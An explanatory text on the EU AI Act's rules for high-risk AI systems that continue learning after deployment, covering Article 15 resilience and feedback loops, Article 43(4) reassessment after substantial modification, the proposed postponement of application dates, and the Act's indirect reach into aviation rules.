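The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, provides for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. High-risk systems under the Act include AI used to select job applicants, to control critical infrastructure, and as a safety component in many regulated products.

Under Article 15, providers must make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They may do so with redundancy, including backups or fail-safe plans. The article does not require a fail-safe design, so providers can choose between stopping and correcting.

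Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. For example, a program that selects job applicants may keep learning from how well the people it selected do at work, but it has no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. If it wrongly rejects people from one university, no new data will correct the mistake, and further training may reinforce it. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

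Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider had already specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The American change control plans for medical devices follow the same principle.

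The exemption fits a system whose changes are narrow. A provider can state that one threshold will move between two values and that accuracy will stay above a certain figure, but saying that the system will learn from its users determines very little. The article covers changes to the system's performance as well as to the system itself, so a provider has to predict results as well as describe a method. The more precise the prediction must be, the less continuous learning the exemption allows. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so they will often be the first to judge whether a change was determined in advance.

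Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The original timetable is therefore reliable only when read with the later amendments.

The Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 requires EU lawmakers to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. The requirements include Article 15, which covers resilience and feedback loops, but not Article 43, so an aircraft maker who wanted changes approved in advance would need a separate provision in aviation law.
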